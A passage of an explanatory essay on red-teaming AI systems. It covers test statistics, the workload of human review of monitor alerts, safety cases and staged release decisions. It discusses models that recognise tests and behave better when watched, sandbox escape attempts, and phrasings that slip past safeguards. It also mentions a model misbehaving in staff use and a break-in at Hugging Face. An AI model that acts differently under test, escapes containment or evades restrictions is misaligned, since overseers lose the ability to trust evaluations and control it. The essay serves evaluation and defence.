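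But security engineers also can't fully repair Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors, or replace the insecure protocol that directs traffic across the internet, so they block known attacks and limit the damage. Similarly, patching an AI system will often mean tightening permissions and improving monitoring now, and perhaps training a better model later. After either kind of repair, the developer should rerun the earlier safety tests as well as the one the system failed.

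People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the question as deeply subjective, even after a public event where judges assessed each report by hand. Security has similar disputes over which findings matter, as with the Air Force report that left out half of them. The problem is smaller for agents than for chatbots, because it is easier to establish whether an agent sent a customer's records to a stranger than whether a joke is offensive. For cases that still depend on judgment, developers can publish their criteria before the test and report how often the judges disagreed.

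The most serious difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The closest equivalent in security is a SOC that has heard about the exercise, which organisations prevent by keeping the exercise secret. A developer can't keep a test secret from a model that can tell an invented company from a real one. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because if a model behaves well 3,000 times only because it recognises the test, those results aren't evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

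It is hard to say how much this has distorted results so far. OpenAI's research model misbehaved in staff use in ways that earlier tests had missed, but OpenAI attributes this to the tests being shorter and less realistic than the real work, and does not report that the model had recognised them. More realistic tests would help with both problems. OpenAI now tests new models in recreations of its employees' real coding sessions, which should be harder to recognise than invented tasks. It also gives a model to its staff under close monitoring before public release. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk outside artificial scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face has made that judgement out of date and realistic tests more urgent.

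### Three thousand attempts without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will give out dangerous instructions. Testers send 3,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind users send, and the chatbot refuses them all. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or about 0.1 per cent. If users make a million similar requests a day, there could be up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer would need three million attempts without a failure to lower the limit to one a day.

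A monitor would help, but people would have to check its alerts. In the worst case of 1,000 failures a day, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of them would flag 900 and miss 100. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other requests, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Checking all 1,900 alerts at five minutes each would take 158 hours, or a day's work for about 20 people. With fewer staff, the developer would soon fall behind, like the government body whose analysts couldn't keep up with their alerts.

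The limit of 1,000 also applies only if future requests resemble the ones in the test, and attackers will make sure that theirs don't. Suppose an odd phrasing always gets past the safeguard but occurs in only one in ten million ordinary requests. The 3,000 attempts had a 0.03 per cent chance of including it, and ordinary users would use it by accident about once every ten days. An attacker who discovers it can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. Something similar happened to the published defences that blocked nearly all the old attacks but failed against most of the new ones. A random sample of ordinary requests is the right way to estimate accidental failures, but finding out what a determined attacker would achieve requires people or programs that keep changing their attacks.

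### From test results to release decisions

Developers have begun to use red-team results in safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing to train their most advanced models by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

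A red-team result can support only part of a safety case. If the case includes the claim that a model can't escape from its sandbox, a failed escape attempt is evidence for that claim, and its strength depends on how long the attackers tried and how capable they were. The failed attempt is not evidence that staff would respond to an escape.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

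| Stage | Main protections | Tests and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Strong models repeatedly try to break out |
| Use by staff | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring | Tests for evading restrictions, and recreated coding sessions |
| Public release | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse | Automated attacks, warnings from staff use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

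This structure follows several lessons from security. It relies on more than one safeguard and uses the results of one stage to decide about the next. OpenAI also says it may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard.

The company still makes that decision itself. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A British bank's managers can't reject the findings of a CBEST test in the same way, because a regulator monitors the repairs.

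Test results can also change the conditions for a release without stopping it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It therefore made Astra the first model in its highest category of cyber risk and required stronger safeguards. This evaluation tested what the model could do, so red-teaming has to test whether the safeguards would prevent criminals from using those abilities.

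Red-team results matter more for a model that anyone can download, because once people have copied it, its developer can't monitor their use, add a filter or withdraw it. Reflection therefore had to settle any doubts about its downloadable Beam model before release, through the tests listed in its technical report, whereas OpenAI can release a model with some remaining doubts and watch what happens.

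Many developers' policies now include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Vague conditions are hard to enforce. OpenAI's 2025 framework rules out releasing a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", a phrase that doesn't specify how many successful red-team attacks would be too many. A developer could set that limit before the test, along with the hours of attack and the number of independent teams. Managers could still overrule the result, but they would have to explain why.
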